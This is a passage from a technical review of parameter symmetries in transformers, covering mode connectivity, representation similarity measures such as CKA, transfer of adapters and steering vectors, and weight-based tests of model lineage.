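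| Alignment | ViT-Base | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Without query-key matrices | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Without value-output matrices | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Without either | 1.48 | 0.37 |

Rotating the residual stream is therefore not enough. Leaving the coordinates inside the attention heads unaligned nearly doubled the barrier for ViT-Base and doubled it for Pythia-160M. In Pythia, aligning the query-key matrices made no difference to the barrier, perhaps because its rotary position encoding restricts them.

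### Position encodings

Tran and colleagues compared models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which have fewer symmetries, with models that add position vectors to the input. If fewer symmetries meant worse alignment, the RoPE models should be harder to connect. In most of their tests, they start from one trained model, replace some of its layers with random weights, and retrain only those layers, using a different seed each time. The resulting models differ only in the retrained layers.

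In six-layer models with a new first attention layer, putting the heads in the right order left most of the barrier in place. Matching the coordinates inside each head removed nearly all of it. The table shows how much of the original barrier remained on CIFAR-10, on average:

| Alignment of the new layer | Added position vectors | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the heads only | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Also an orthogonal first guess inside each head | 10.2% | 12.5% |
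| Complete method | 8.7% | 9.2% |

In these figures, connectivity appears to depend only weakly on the position encoding, at least when only one layer differs, although Tran and colleagues conclude that the dependence is crucial. RoPE removes most of the freedom between queries and keys, yet the remaining barrier is almost the same. Evidently, either the few matrices that RoPE allows are enough to lower the barrier, or most of the reduction comes from the freedom between values and outputs, which RoPE leaves intact.

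When they retrained the whole model, they found linear connectivity only on small datasets. They did not find it on ImageNet or on three large text collections (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and the One Billion Word benchmark), even after trying many seeds and head orders. They suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for straight low-loss paths.

The method Tran and colleagues used may instead have missed the paths. It matches the weights of the heads and the feed-forward layers without using the loss, and it leaves out the rotation of the residual stream, the step that enabled Theus and colleagues to find such paths. Tran and colleagues explain that a failed search proves little, because ruling out a straight path would require knowing every symmetry of the model and being sure of having found the best alignment among them. Neither is possible at present.

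### AdamW and Muon

Adam favours particular coordinates of the residual stream and Muon does not, so the choice of optimiser might affect how well two models align. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters on five text collections, using AdamW for some and Muon for others. They aligned pairs trained with the same optimiser by the learned matching of Theus and colleagues. They then tried a path with one bend, whose corner is a third set of weights that they trained to keep the loss low. The barriers are averages over five seeds:

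| Training text | AdamW, straight | Muon, straight | AdamW, one bend | Muon, one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The straight-path results are a useful replication. On BookCorpus, the barrier of 0.34 is close to the 0.41 that Theus and colleagues had measured on one pair. On three of the collections where Tran and colleagues found no connectivity, the barriers lie between 0.18 and 0.45. That is not zero, but it is far below the barriers of plain averaging in comparable models. (The models of Tran and colleagues had 12 layers, so the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable.)

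Muon pairs had slightly lower barriers than AdamW pairs on all five collections, but apart from Enwik8 the differences were small. Adam's preferred coordinates therefore don't seem to be much of an obstacle. This is plausible, because a rotation can move the large coordinates of one model to the positions they occupy in the other.

The near-zero barriers on the bent paths are not especially remarkable, because the corner is a complete model with its own 30 million adjustable weights, and researchers had already found low-loss curves between separately trained networks without aligning them. A bent path shows that the two models belong to a connected region of low loss, but that region may still curve around areas of high loss.

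Zhang and colleagues also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model by a bent path, using a version of GPT-2 with about 50 million parameters. The validation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at seven points along the path, but the weights changed a good deal. For one feed-forward matrix, the stable rank rose steadily from 60.6 at the AdamW end to 139.9 at the Muon end. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so the rise means that the singular values became more equal.

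Their theoretical example uses a dataset and a network with only two hidden ReLU units. Under suitable settings, AdamW and Muon reach different zero-loss solutions. Two solutions from the same optimiser can be joined by a zero-loss path, after reordering the units if necessary, but any path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution, straight or curved, must pass through a loss of at least 0.5. This separation depends on the network being small, because all zero-loss solutions are connected in sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer. The example still shows that symmetries can't account for every barrier.

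As they describe it, the learned matching replaces the separate matrices of each head with the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O before aligning two models. The average of two products of rank d_h generally has rank 2d_h, which is too high for a head of size d_h to represent. If the method interpolates the products themselves, the intermediate models have larger heads than the two original models, which may make a low barrier easier to reach. Li and Shen avoid this by aligning the separate matrices.

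### Does a low barrier mean one shared basin?

Li and Shen infer from their results that large models are related versions of one another in a shared region of low loss, rather than isolated points in weight space. Theus and colleagues similarly describe alignment as moving two models into the same basin. The paths are real, since alignment with exact symmetries does not change what either model computes, but it is less clear whether they justify the broader conclusion about how the models are related.

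Results from learned matching are hard to interpret, mainly because the matching is trained on the same loss that the barrier measures. For Pythia-1B, the rotation of the residual stream and the value-output matrices alone have about 10.5 million free dimensions. Adjusting them to lower the loss of the mixed models is a restricted kind of fine-tuning, in which every model on the line except the two endpoints can improve. Finding a low-loss path this way shows that one exists, but not that the two models were nearly the same to begin with.

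Li and Shen's perplexities show the effect. Pythia is a general language model, but they used WikiText both to train the alignment and to test it. One Pythia-1B model has a perplexity of 17.69. A tenth of the way along the aligned path, perplexity falls to 12.99. It then climbs to 22.25 at the midpoint, falls again to 13.12 and ends at 17.64. The reported barrier of 0.23 compares the peak with the two ends. By our calculation, the loss rises by ln(22.25 / 12.99), or about 0.54, between the first low point and the midpoint. Taken as a path of its own, the segment between the models at 12.99 and 13.12 has a barrier of 0.53.

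The dip in perplexity appears only after alignment. Without alignment, perplexity a tenth of the way along the path is 23.82, higher than at the end. The dip is also missing when the end models had already trained on the data used for alignment. The ViT models had trained on ImageNet, and their accuracy a tenth of the way along the path from the better model was at most 0.07 percentage points higher than at the end. The most likely explanation is that alignment adapts the mixed Pythia models to the style of WikiText but leaves the end models unchanged.

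The same calculation for the other language models gives a considerably higher rise in most cases:

| Models | Lowest perplexity on the path | Highest perplexity | Reported barrier | Rise from lowest to highest (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42.77 | 68.91 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-160M | 45.44 | 82.47 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-410M | 16.72 | 33.76 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1B | 12.99 | 22.25 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
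| Pythia-1.4B | 11.84 | 20.43 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9.72 | 15.71 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 11.73 | 26.72 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B | 9.84 | 51.80 | 1.53 | 1.66 |

The difference matters most for Pythia-70M, which has the lowest reported barrier. Its peak perplexity of 68.91 is only slightly above those of its ends, 63.09 and 66.30, but far above the 42.77 of another model on the same line. A fairer test would fine-tune both ends on WikiText before measuring the barrier, or align the models on text similar to their original training data. The experiments of Theus and colleagues are less open to this objection, because their models trained on the same data before and during alignment.

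Other tasks confirm that the models in the middle have lost something. Li and Shen gave Pythia-1B three multiple-choice tests without further training:

| Model | SciQ | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.90 | 70.95 | 56.73 |
| Mixed without alignment | 35.50 | 54.35 | 29.08 |
| Mixed after learned matching | 64.80 | 55.98 | 36.57 |
| Mixed after two-sided matching | 64.40 | 56.42 | 37.16 |

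Guessing gives an accuracy of about 25 per cent on SciQ and ARC-Easy and 50 per cent on PIQA. Alignment recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on SciQ, a test of scientific knowledge, but little on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations. Two-sided matching had a clearly lower barrier than learned matching but was no better on SciQ. Li and Shen point out that they used only some hundreds of millions of tokens for the alignment, none of them from these tasks. More training might therefore help, but it would also make the alignment more like fine-tuning.

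Low barriers would be easier to interpret if we knew, as a control, how low the same matching could bring the barrier between two models with little in common. Neither Theus and colleagues nor Li and Shen report such a test. The Hugging Face and OLMo pairs come closest, and their higher barriers at least show that the method doesn't connect every pair equally well.

A shared basin would also have to hold more than two models. If we align models 2 and 3 with model 1, the loss may be low along the lines from model 1 to each of them but not along the line between models 2 and 3. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) makes this distinction for permutations. According to the paper, earlier evidence supported only the weaker claim that each pair has a suitable permutation. The paper offers first evidence for the stronger claim, that one permutation per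 network works for all pairs at once, by showing that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider. Theus and colleagues leave the alignment of more than two transformers to future work.

Finally, the pretrained models may not be as independent as they seem. Entezari and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that networks that share the early part of their training are often linearly connected without any alignment. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) treats shared early training and permutation as the two known ways to obtain connected networks. Two runs that share only their random initial weights may still keep some coordinates in common, which would leave fewer differences for alignment to correct.

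Li and Shen describe their pairs as independently trained but do not say whether the two Pythia runs of each size, or the two OLMo runs, started from the same weights. Their results before alignment are weak evidence that the Pythia-6.9B runs did. Halfway between the two unaligned Pythia-6.9B models, perplexity is 558, while for the Hugging Face and OLMo pairs it is about 28,000 and 31,000. Some shared coordinates would explain the difference, but the midpoint for Pythia-160M reaches 36,100, so the pattern doesn't hold for every size. EleutherAI has published the Pythia weights from before the first training step, so one could check directly by comparing the two files.

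## What can be compared between two models

A comparison of two models is meaningful only if it gives the same answer for every functionally equivalent version of them. Otherwise the answer depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A measure s should therefore satisfy

s(g·θ₁, h·θ₂) = s(θ₁, θ₂) for all symmetries g and h

Here g and h can differ, because each model comes in its own coordinates.

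### A model and its rotated copy

If we absorb a model's gains and rotate its residual stream by a random Q, the resulting model computes the same function, but its weights look unrelated to the original's. Over random rotations, the cosine similarity between the embedding matrices W_E and W_E Q averages zero, and its typical size is at most 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096.

The activations also change, but their geometry does not. The rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) has this effect on three tokens:

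| Token | Original stream | Rotated stream |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| B | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
| C | (0, 5) | (4, 3) |

In both models, the distances are 4.47 between A and B, 3.16 between A and C, and 7.07 between B and C. The angles are also the same, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. But the original's first coordinate has a correlation of −0.40 with the copy's first coordinate.

A comparison can satisfy the rule either by using quantities that the symmetries don't change, such as XXᵀ, or by aligning the models first. A poor alignment makes the models look more different than they are. The loss barrier without alignment breaks the rule, since it was 6.36 between TinyLlama and a relabelled copy of itself.

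### Measures and their invariances

Let H₁ and H₂ hold the activations of two models on the same n tokens, with the mean of each column subtracted. The usual measures differ in which changes of coordinates leave them the same:

| Measure | What it compares | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate correlation | coordinate i with coordinate i | positive rescaling of single coordinates |
| Matched correlation | each coordinate with its best partner, whatever the sign | also signed permutations |
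| Procrustes distance | the activations after the best rotation | rotations |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | the dot products between tokens | rotations and a common scale |
| Canonical correlation | the best-correlated linear combinations of coordinates | all invertible matrices |

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. Each model has an n-by-n table of dot products between tokens, H₁H₁ᵀ or H₂H₂ᵀ. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, read as long vectors. Multiplying out the traces gives a form that is easier to compute:

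CKA = ‖H₂ᵀH₁‖² / (‖H₁ᵀH₁‖ · ‖H₂ᵀH₂‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the models may have streams of different widths. A rotation of either stream cancels in the table of dot products, which is also how *AttnDiff* (2026) proves the invariance. CKA and the Procrustes distance both depend on the singular values of H₂ᵀH₁, but Procrustes adds them up while CKA adds up their squares.

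Canonical correlation finds two combinations of coordinates, one from each model, that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Suppose four tokens have the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in model 1, and model 2 has the same activations with the first coordinate tripled. All canonical correlations are 1, but CKA is 0.78.

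### Why ignore rotations but not stretching?

Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons against canonical correlation, although a linear next layer can undo a stretch as easily as a rotation, which seems to favour it.

A similarity measure that is unchanged when any invertible matrix is applied to the activations needs more examples than the activations have coordinates. Otherwise, some invertible matrix normally turns any set of activations into any other, so the measure gives every pair of models the same score. With a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, for example, such a measure could not distinguish models using only 1,000 tokens.

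"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that differences in how much activations vary along each direction carry information. Networks trained from different random weights have similar large principal components, and distances between examples, which depend mostly on those components, are useful in practice. Canonical correlation ignores these differences in variation, so it would give the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components as to two that agree only in their smallest.

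They also argue that stretching a network's inputs changes what it learns in training, while rotating them does not, at least over many runs from Gaussian initial weights. Stretching has this effect because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

For transformers, the architecture provides a more direct reason. RMSNorm without gains lets through rotations and a common scale and nothing else, and these are exactly the changes that CKA ignores. This match holds only for the residual stream, and even there it needs some care:

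- With gains in place, one should record the stream before normalisation. An equivalent model can have different gains, and its normalised vectors are then not a rotation of the original's.
- In a LayerNorm model, one should first subtract each token's mean, which the write matrices can change without any effect on the output. The column means that CKA subtracts are a different matter.
- Queries, keys and values have more freedom than CKA allows for, so their CKA can fall even though the function is unchanged. Attention scores are safer to compare.
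- The hidden units of a GELU layer have less freedom. CKA gives a perfect score to a rotated set of units, although rotating them would change what the layer computes.

### When CKA is misleadingly high

The main later criticism of CKA is that it overstates similarity when there are few examples. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a corrected estimator for this reason.

CKA in its original form is biased upward when there are more dimensions than examples, which is also when canonical correlation is useless. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each model's table of dot products has large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and any two such tables look alike. For independent Gaussian activations with n tokens and d dimensions, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 200 tokens and 8,192 dimensions, this is 8,192/8,392 = 0.976.

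The corrected estimator leaves out each token's dot product with itself. It averages about zero for unrelated activations and can be slightly negative. Using more text also lowers the uncorrected score for unrelated activations, which would average 0.09 with ten times as many tokens as dimensions.

Neither remedy helps when a few directions have very large variance. Suppose two models share a single direction with variance 100, and each has 999 other directions with variance 1 that are unrelated between the models. Even with unlimited text, CKA is 100²/(100² + 999) = 0.91. Because language models can have outlier coordinates, a high CKA between them may reflect agreement in very few directions.

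### Does the argument hold for Adam?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotations because gradient descent commutes with them. Adam commutes only with signed permutations, so by the same reasoning a measure should ignore those and no other rotations. The coordinate axes that Adam's updates depend on would then count as a real property of a model.

For some purposes, a model and its rotated copy can be treated as the same model. But rounding to 4 bits can ruin the original and do little harm to the copy, even though the CKA between the two is 1. Studies of quantisation, individual coordinates or the course of training therefore need a measure that can distinguish them.

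The optimiser is irrelevant when comparing what models compute, because a rotated copy of a model gives the same outputs however its weights were obtained. Under Adam, rotations affect training just as other linear maps do, which removes one reason for treating them differently. For the residual stream, the properties of RMSNorm are enough to justify the distinction.

### Moving vectors, autoencoders and updates

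Researchers also move objects from one model to another, and these objects have to change coordinates with the model. A steering vector is a vector that one adds to the stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. An update is the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. If the stream turns from X into XQ, they change as follows:

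| Object | Original | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | v | vQ |
| Autoencoder's encoder | W_enc | QᵀW_enc |
| Autoencoder's decoder and its bias | W_dec, b_dec | W_dec Q, b_dec Q |
| Update to a read matrix | ΔW | QᵀΔW |
| Update to a write matrix | ΔW | ΔW Q |

These rules hold for any rotation once the gains are absorbed. (An update to a read matrix that was trained with gains D in place becomes QᵀDΔW.) Adam's running average of the gradient follows the same rules as an update, but its running average of the squared gradient can be transformed only under a signed permutation. After a general rotation, the correct values would depend on products of different entries of the gradient, which Adam doesn't store.

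In the adapter test in John Sweeney's *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, leaving out the signs lowered the accuracy from 0.944 to 0.523, below the 0.622 obtained by copying the adapter unchanged. Without the signs, about half of the coordinates point the wrong way, and the expected squared error is 2‖ΔW‖², twice the error of leaving out the update. In the same test on TinyLlama, the signed permutation preserved the full accuracy of 0.950, compared with 0.795 without signs and 0.740 without the adapter.

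Sweeney also transferred steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal between relabelled versions of TinyLlama. The vectors' effects matched to within 0.00003 across versions, but the lists of their ten largest coordinates shared almost no entries.

### Models from one base keep their coordinates

In these tests, Sweeney had relabelled the models' coordinates on purpose, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. When Sweeney compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with its mathematics version, 96.2 per cent of coordinates were matched to the same coordinate in the other model. The figure was 100 per cent for the pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and for TinyLlama and two versions of it trained further on other text.

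Refitting the coordinates in such cases mostly adds errors. Sweeney moved objects between the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model and the mathematics version, either unchanged or after fitting a transformation to their activations:

| Object and direction | Unchanged | Permutation | Signed permutation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, maths to base (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| Adapter, base to maths (accuracy) | 0.654 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
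| Autoencoder, base to maths (error, lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.817 | 0.942 | 1.115 |
| Steering, base to maths (effect) | 1.176 | 1.133 | 1.144 | 1.342 |
| Steering, maths to base (effect) | 0.938 | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.794 |

The unchanged object was best or within 0.001 of the best in every row except one, where a rotation gave a stronger steering effect. The signed permutation fitted on one sample of text had 29 negative signs, none of which recurred in all four samples.

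An adapter can transfer poorly even between models that share coordinates. The adapter trained on the base model raised the mathematics model's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654, while the adapter trained on the mathematics model raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844. The coordinates are the same in both directions, so the difference must come from how the two models use them.

The same holds for merging. Sweeney fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B separately on news topics and on restaurant and shop reviews, then averaged the weights of the two models. The averaged model classified 91.2 per cent of the news articles correctly without any alignment. Applying a random signed permutation to one model before averaging reduced accuracy to 27.0 per cent, close to chance for four topics. Fitting a signed permutation to realign the models restored accuracy to 91.3 per cent, and fitting a rotation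 after gain absorption restored it to 90.6 per cent.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, offer an explanation for why coordinates persist. The loss is constant along the directions of a symmetry, so its gradient has no component in those directions. They conclude that ideal gradient descent leaves a model's coordinates where they started. This is slightly too strong, because steps that individually contain no rotation can still add up to a net rotation, just as a falling cat can turn over without ever having any angular momentum. Adam's steps also don't follow the gradient exactly, as Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge. The argument makes slow drift plausible, but the rate has to be measured experimentally.

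Their experiments suggest that it is very slow. They replaced the embedding of Qwen2.5-0.5B with zeros and trained the model on text tokenised differently. After 4.8 billion tokens, all 896 coordinates of the new embedding matched those of the old one, evidently because the remaining layers still used the old coordinates. They also trained four models of 291 million parameters from two random seeds on two datasets. Models with the same seed had matching coordinates even when their data differed, but the embeddings of models with different seeds showed no significant match, even with the same data. If two Pythia runs did start from the same weights, their coordinates should match too.

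More distantly related models may still need alignment. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) applied alignment to task arithmetic, which subtracts one model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and adds the difference to another model. Task arithmetic often works poorly if the models have diverged during training. The paper first aligns the models by permutations, rotations and rescaling, using either weights or activations, and adapts the method to gated layers and to heads that share keys and values. It reports that a model without reasoning training gained advanced reasoning skills this way, with consistently better results than ordinary task arithmetic. This need not conflict with Sweeney's finding, which concerns close relatives of one base model.

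### Tracing a model's descent

Because coordinates persist through further training, one can often recognise a model's parent from its weights or activations. Sweeney measured the fraction of coordinates in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that matched the same-numbered coordinate in each of three possible parents. It was 1.000 for the actual parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0.915 for the closely related Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 0.002 for the older Qwen2-1.5B.

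This test works only if nobody has tried to hide the model's origin. A developer who violates a licence could permute the coordinates and reduce the fraction to almost zero without hurting performance. A reliable lineage test therefore has to satisfy the rule at the start of this section.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, designed a fingerprint with this in mind. They found that the weights of a model and its fine-tuned descendants have a high cosine similarity, while separately trained models are close to zero. To protect the comparison against permutations and rotations, they multiply matrices so that the changes cancel. With activations as rows, their three products are

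W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ,  W_E W_V W_O W_Eᵀ  and  W_E W₁ W₂ W_Eᵀ

A rotation turns W_E into W_E Q and W_Q into QᵀW_Q, so Q cancels in the product. The matrices A and B inside the heads cancel in the same way. Zeng, Wang and colleagues turn the result into a picture of a dog, so that a company can publish the fingerprint without revealing its weights. Similar pictures indicate a shared base model. In a test with 72 people, 94.74 per cent of the judgements were correct.

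The products overlook the gains. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rotate the stream, replace the gains D with arbitrary new gains D′ and change each read matrix from W_in to D′⁻¹QᵀDW_in. The function stays the same, but Q no longer cancels. They compared several models with Llama 2 7B:

| Model | HuRef's three similarities | p-value of the robust test |
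|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, fine-tuned from Llama 2 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| AmberChat, unrelated | 0.13, −0.01, 0.02 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 7B, trained separately | 0.09, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 7B itself, disguised | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna 7B, disguised | 0.16, 0.09, 0.10 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The disguised copy of Llama 2 looks like an unrelated model by HuRef's measure. In theory, this is simple to fix by absorbing the gains first. The first product then becomes W_E DW_Q W_KᵀDW_Eᵀ, which the disguise leaves unchanged, and the same correction works for the other products.

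### Tests of independence

The p-values in the table come from a different approach, in which Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues test whether two models started from independent random weights. Models with independent initial weights count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

A basic test of whether two models are independent uses the permutation symmetry of hidden units. Every order of the units is equally likely at initialisation, and reordering them before training with gradient descent or Adam has the same effect as reordering them afterwards. When the hidden units of two independent models are paired by similarity, every pairing is therefore equally likely. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position. The rank correlation between the paired positions gives an exact p-value, which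 is the probability that independent models would produce a pairing at least this orderly.

The test correctly identified the 69 related pairs among all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The related pairs included some with Llemma, which had received 750 billion tokens of further training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

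Shuffling the hidden units would defeat this test, so the paper also gives a robust version for gated layers. Any reordering of the units must apply to both read matrices, W₁ and W₃, so the robust test pairs the two models' units once by their values in ZW₁ and once by their values in ZW₃, then checks whether the two pairings agree. The pairings agree for related models, whatever the order of the units. Rotating the stream doesn't affect the test, because it leaves the hidden units unchanged.

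The p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, though there is no proof that this always holds. The value of 0.05 for LLaMA 7B is unremarkable among so many pairs. In a separate check, two OLMo models trained on the same data with different seeds gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 as training went on. The decline may be chance, but it would be worth checking whether it continues beyond the experiment's 18 billion tokens. The p-values for related pairs are hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller, so a strict threshold would avoid mistaking independent models for related ones.

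The test is hard to evade. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues replaced each feed-forward layer of Vicuna in turn with one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original, and the test still linked every new layer to Llama 2. The test can also identify which parts of one model came from another. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test matched the smaller model's 28 blocks to all of the larger model's 32 except blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29.

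### Fitting the hidden rotation

Finding a rotation that aligns two models well is not enough to establish that one descends from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tried to solve for the rotation that an owner had applied and then undo it, but the fitted matrix also aligned independent models, which made the result unreliable.

Zhang and Goldstein also fit a rotation, by solving the Procrustes problem for the embeddings of the tokens that two models share, but they test its form rather than its fit. They look for the permutation P closest to the fitted rotation Q and compute t = tr(PᵀQ), which is d if Q is itself a permutation. For unrelated models, they treat Q as uniformly random and estimate

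p ≈ d! · exp(−t²/2)

where the factor d! allows for the number of permutations searched. With d = 896, t has to exceed about 102 before p drops below 1. In the experiment with the new tokens, t was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens and 179.6 after 3.3 billion, which already gives a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

On LeaFBench, a collection of related and unrelated models, the method classified every pair correctly. HuRef was 99.2 per cent accurate, and a fingerprint based on the CKA of activations was 89.2 per cent accurate. But a general rotation should prevent the p-value from revealing that two models are related. If the owner has applied a random Q, the fitted rotation is that Q, and the test's null hypothesis is that unrelated models also give a random rotation. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of transformations might escape detection.

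A similar limit applies to AWM, the successor of HuRef. Zeng, Chen and colleagues match the embedding coordinates of two models by a signed permutation, then compare the query and key matrices with the corrected form of CKA. They tested 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The table gives the area under the curve, which is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one:

| Method | All related pairs | After long further training |
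|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 0.879 |
| CKA of activations | 0.778 | 0.857 |

Some of these models had received up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, which is strong evidence that coordinates persist. But AWM allows only signed permutations of the stream, on the grounds that RMSNorm with gains rules out other rotations. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues got around this restriction by changing the gains and the read matrices together. AWM's first step would find no matching coordinates in a model disguised this way.

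The CKA of activations was a poor test for copying because it gave many unrelated pairs scores above 0.8. Sampling bias may be part of the reason, but separately trained models may also represent the same text in similar ways. If so, the high scores would reflect real similarity but still be useless as evidence of copying.

Singular values can also be compared between models, because rotating a matrix on either side leaves them unchanged. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues of attention weights, and this fingerprint changed little even when fine-tuning had badly damaged Llama 2 7B. GhostSpec, described in the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), uses the singular values of products of attention matrices. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also uses the directions in which the weights are largest, to distinguish closely related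 models in the same family.

Whether the singular values stay the same under every symmetry depends on the matrix. Those of W_Q alone can change when W_Q is multiplied by a general invertible matrix A and W_K by A⁻ᵀ to compensate. This leaves the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ unchanged, but they can still change if the normalisation gains are rescaled and the weights adjusted to match. Neither change affects the product DW_Q W_KᵀD, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains. A rotation Q of the residual stream turns this product into Qᵀ(DW_Q W_KᵀD)Q, which has the same singular values and eigenvalues.

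## Do independently trained transformers share internal representations?

The claim that two separately trained models share representations can mean at least four different things. Here H₁ and H₂ are again the models' centred activations on the same tokens, taken from the residual stream:

| Claim | In symbols | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Same up to a permutation, perhaps with signs | H₂ ≈ H₁P | On new text, a permutation predicts activations about as well as freer maps do, and coordinates keep their partners across kinds of text |
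| Same up to a rotation and a common scale | H₂ ≈ cH₁Q | On new text, a rotation predicts nearly all the variance |
| Same up to a linear map | H₂ ≈ H₁A, with A invertible | Linear maps in both directions predict nearly all the variance on new text |
| Alike in which inputs lie close together | none | The models' lists of nearest neighbours largely agree, for small neighbourhoods as well as large ones |

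A permutation is a special rotation, and a rotation is a special linear map, so agreement up to a permutation implies agreement up to a rotation, which implies agreement up to a linear map. Agreement about neighbours is weaker than agreement up to a rotation, because rotations preserve distances and therefore neighbours. It does not follow from agreement up to a linear map, which can change which points are nearest. For example, among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest to the origin is (1, 0), but after tripling the first coordinate, the nearest is (0, 2). *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) allows only rotations when aligning models, because a general linear map can change the geometry being compared.

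### The argument from symmetry

The rotation symmetry suggests an argument for shared representations:

1. Rotating a model's residual stream leaves its function unchanged and changes its representations only by that rotation.
2. Separately trained models differ largely by such a rotation.
3. They therefore share their representations up to a rotation.

The first premise is exact, but its converse is false, because two models can compute the same function with quite different representations. For example, two small networks can both decide whether two bits a and b differ. Network 1 has the hidden units ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) and adds them. Network 2 has the hidden units ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1) and subtracts twice the second from the first.

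| Input | Hidden units of network 1 | Hidden units of network 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Network 1's hidden layer maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point, and network 2's maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point. So no map in either direction, linear or not, turns one network's hidden activations into the other's. Nearest neighbours also differ between the networks, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) coincide in network 1 but are further apart than any other pair in network 2.

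Equal outputs do constrain the last layer of a language model. Let h₁ and h₂ be the final normalised vectors of two models for the same text. If the models predict the same probabilities, their next-token scores can differ only by a constant, which the softmax ignores. Subtracting the score of one fixed token from all the others removes the constant and gives

h₁V₁ = h₂V₂

where the columns of V₁ and V₂ are differences between columns of the two output layers. The vocabulary is much larger than d, so V₂ normally has rank d and a right inverse V₂⁺. Then h₂ = h₁V₁V₂⁺, which is one linear map for all texts. It need not be a rotation.

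*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to a 2021 paper by Roeder and colleagues. It also cites later work showing that the result is fragile, because two models can predict nearly the same distributions, as measured by KL divergence, and still have dissimilar final vectors.

Nelson and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of models with equal outputs have nearly the same representations, up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, provided that the remaining layers hardly stretch or compress distances. Network 1 violates this condition because its output weights map the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same number. A language model's later layers probably violate it too, because many different texts have the same likely next word. Nelson and colleagues consider the condition mild but acknowledge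 that it is hard to test.

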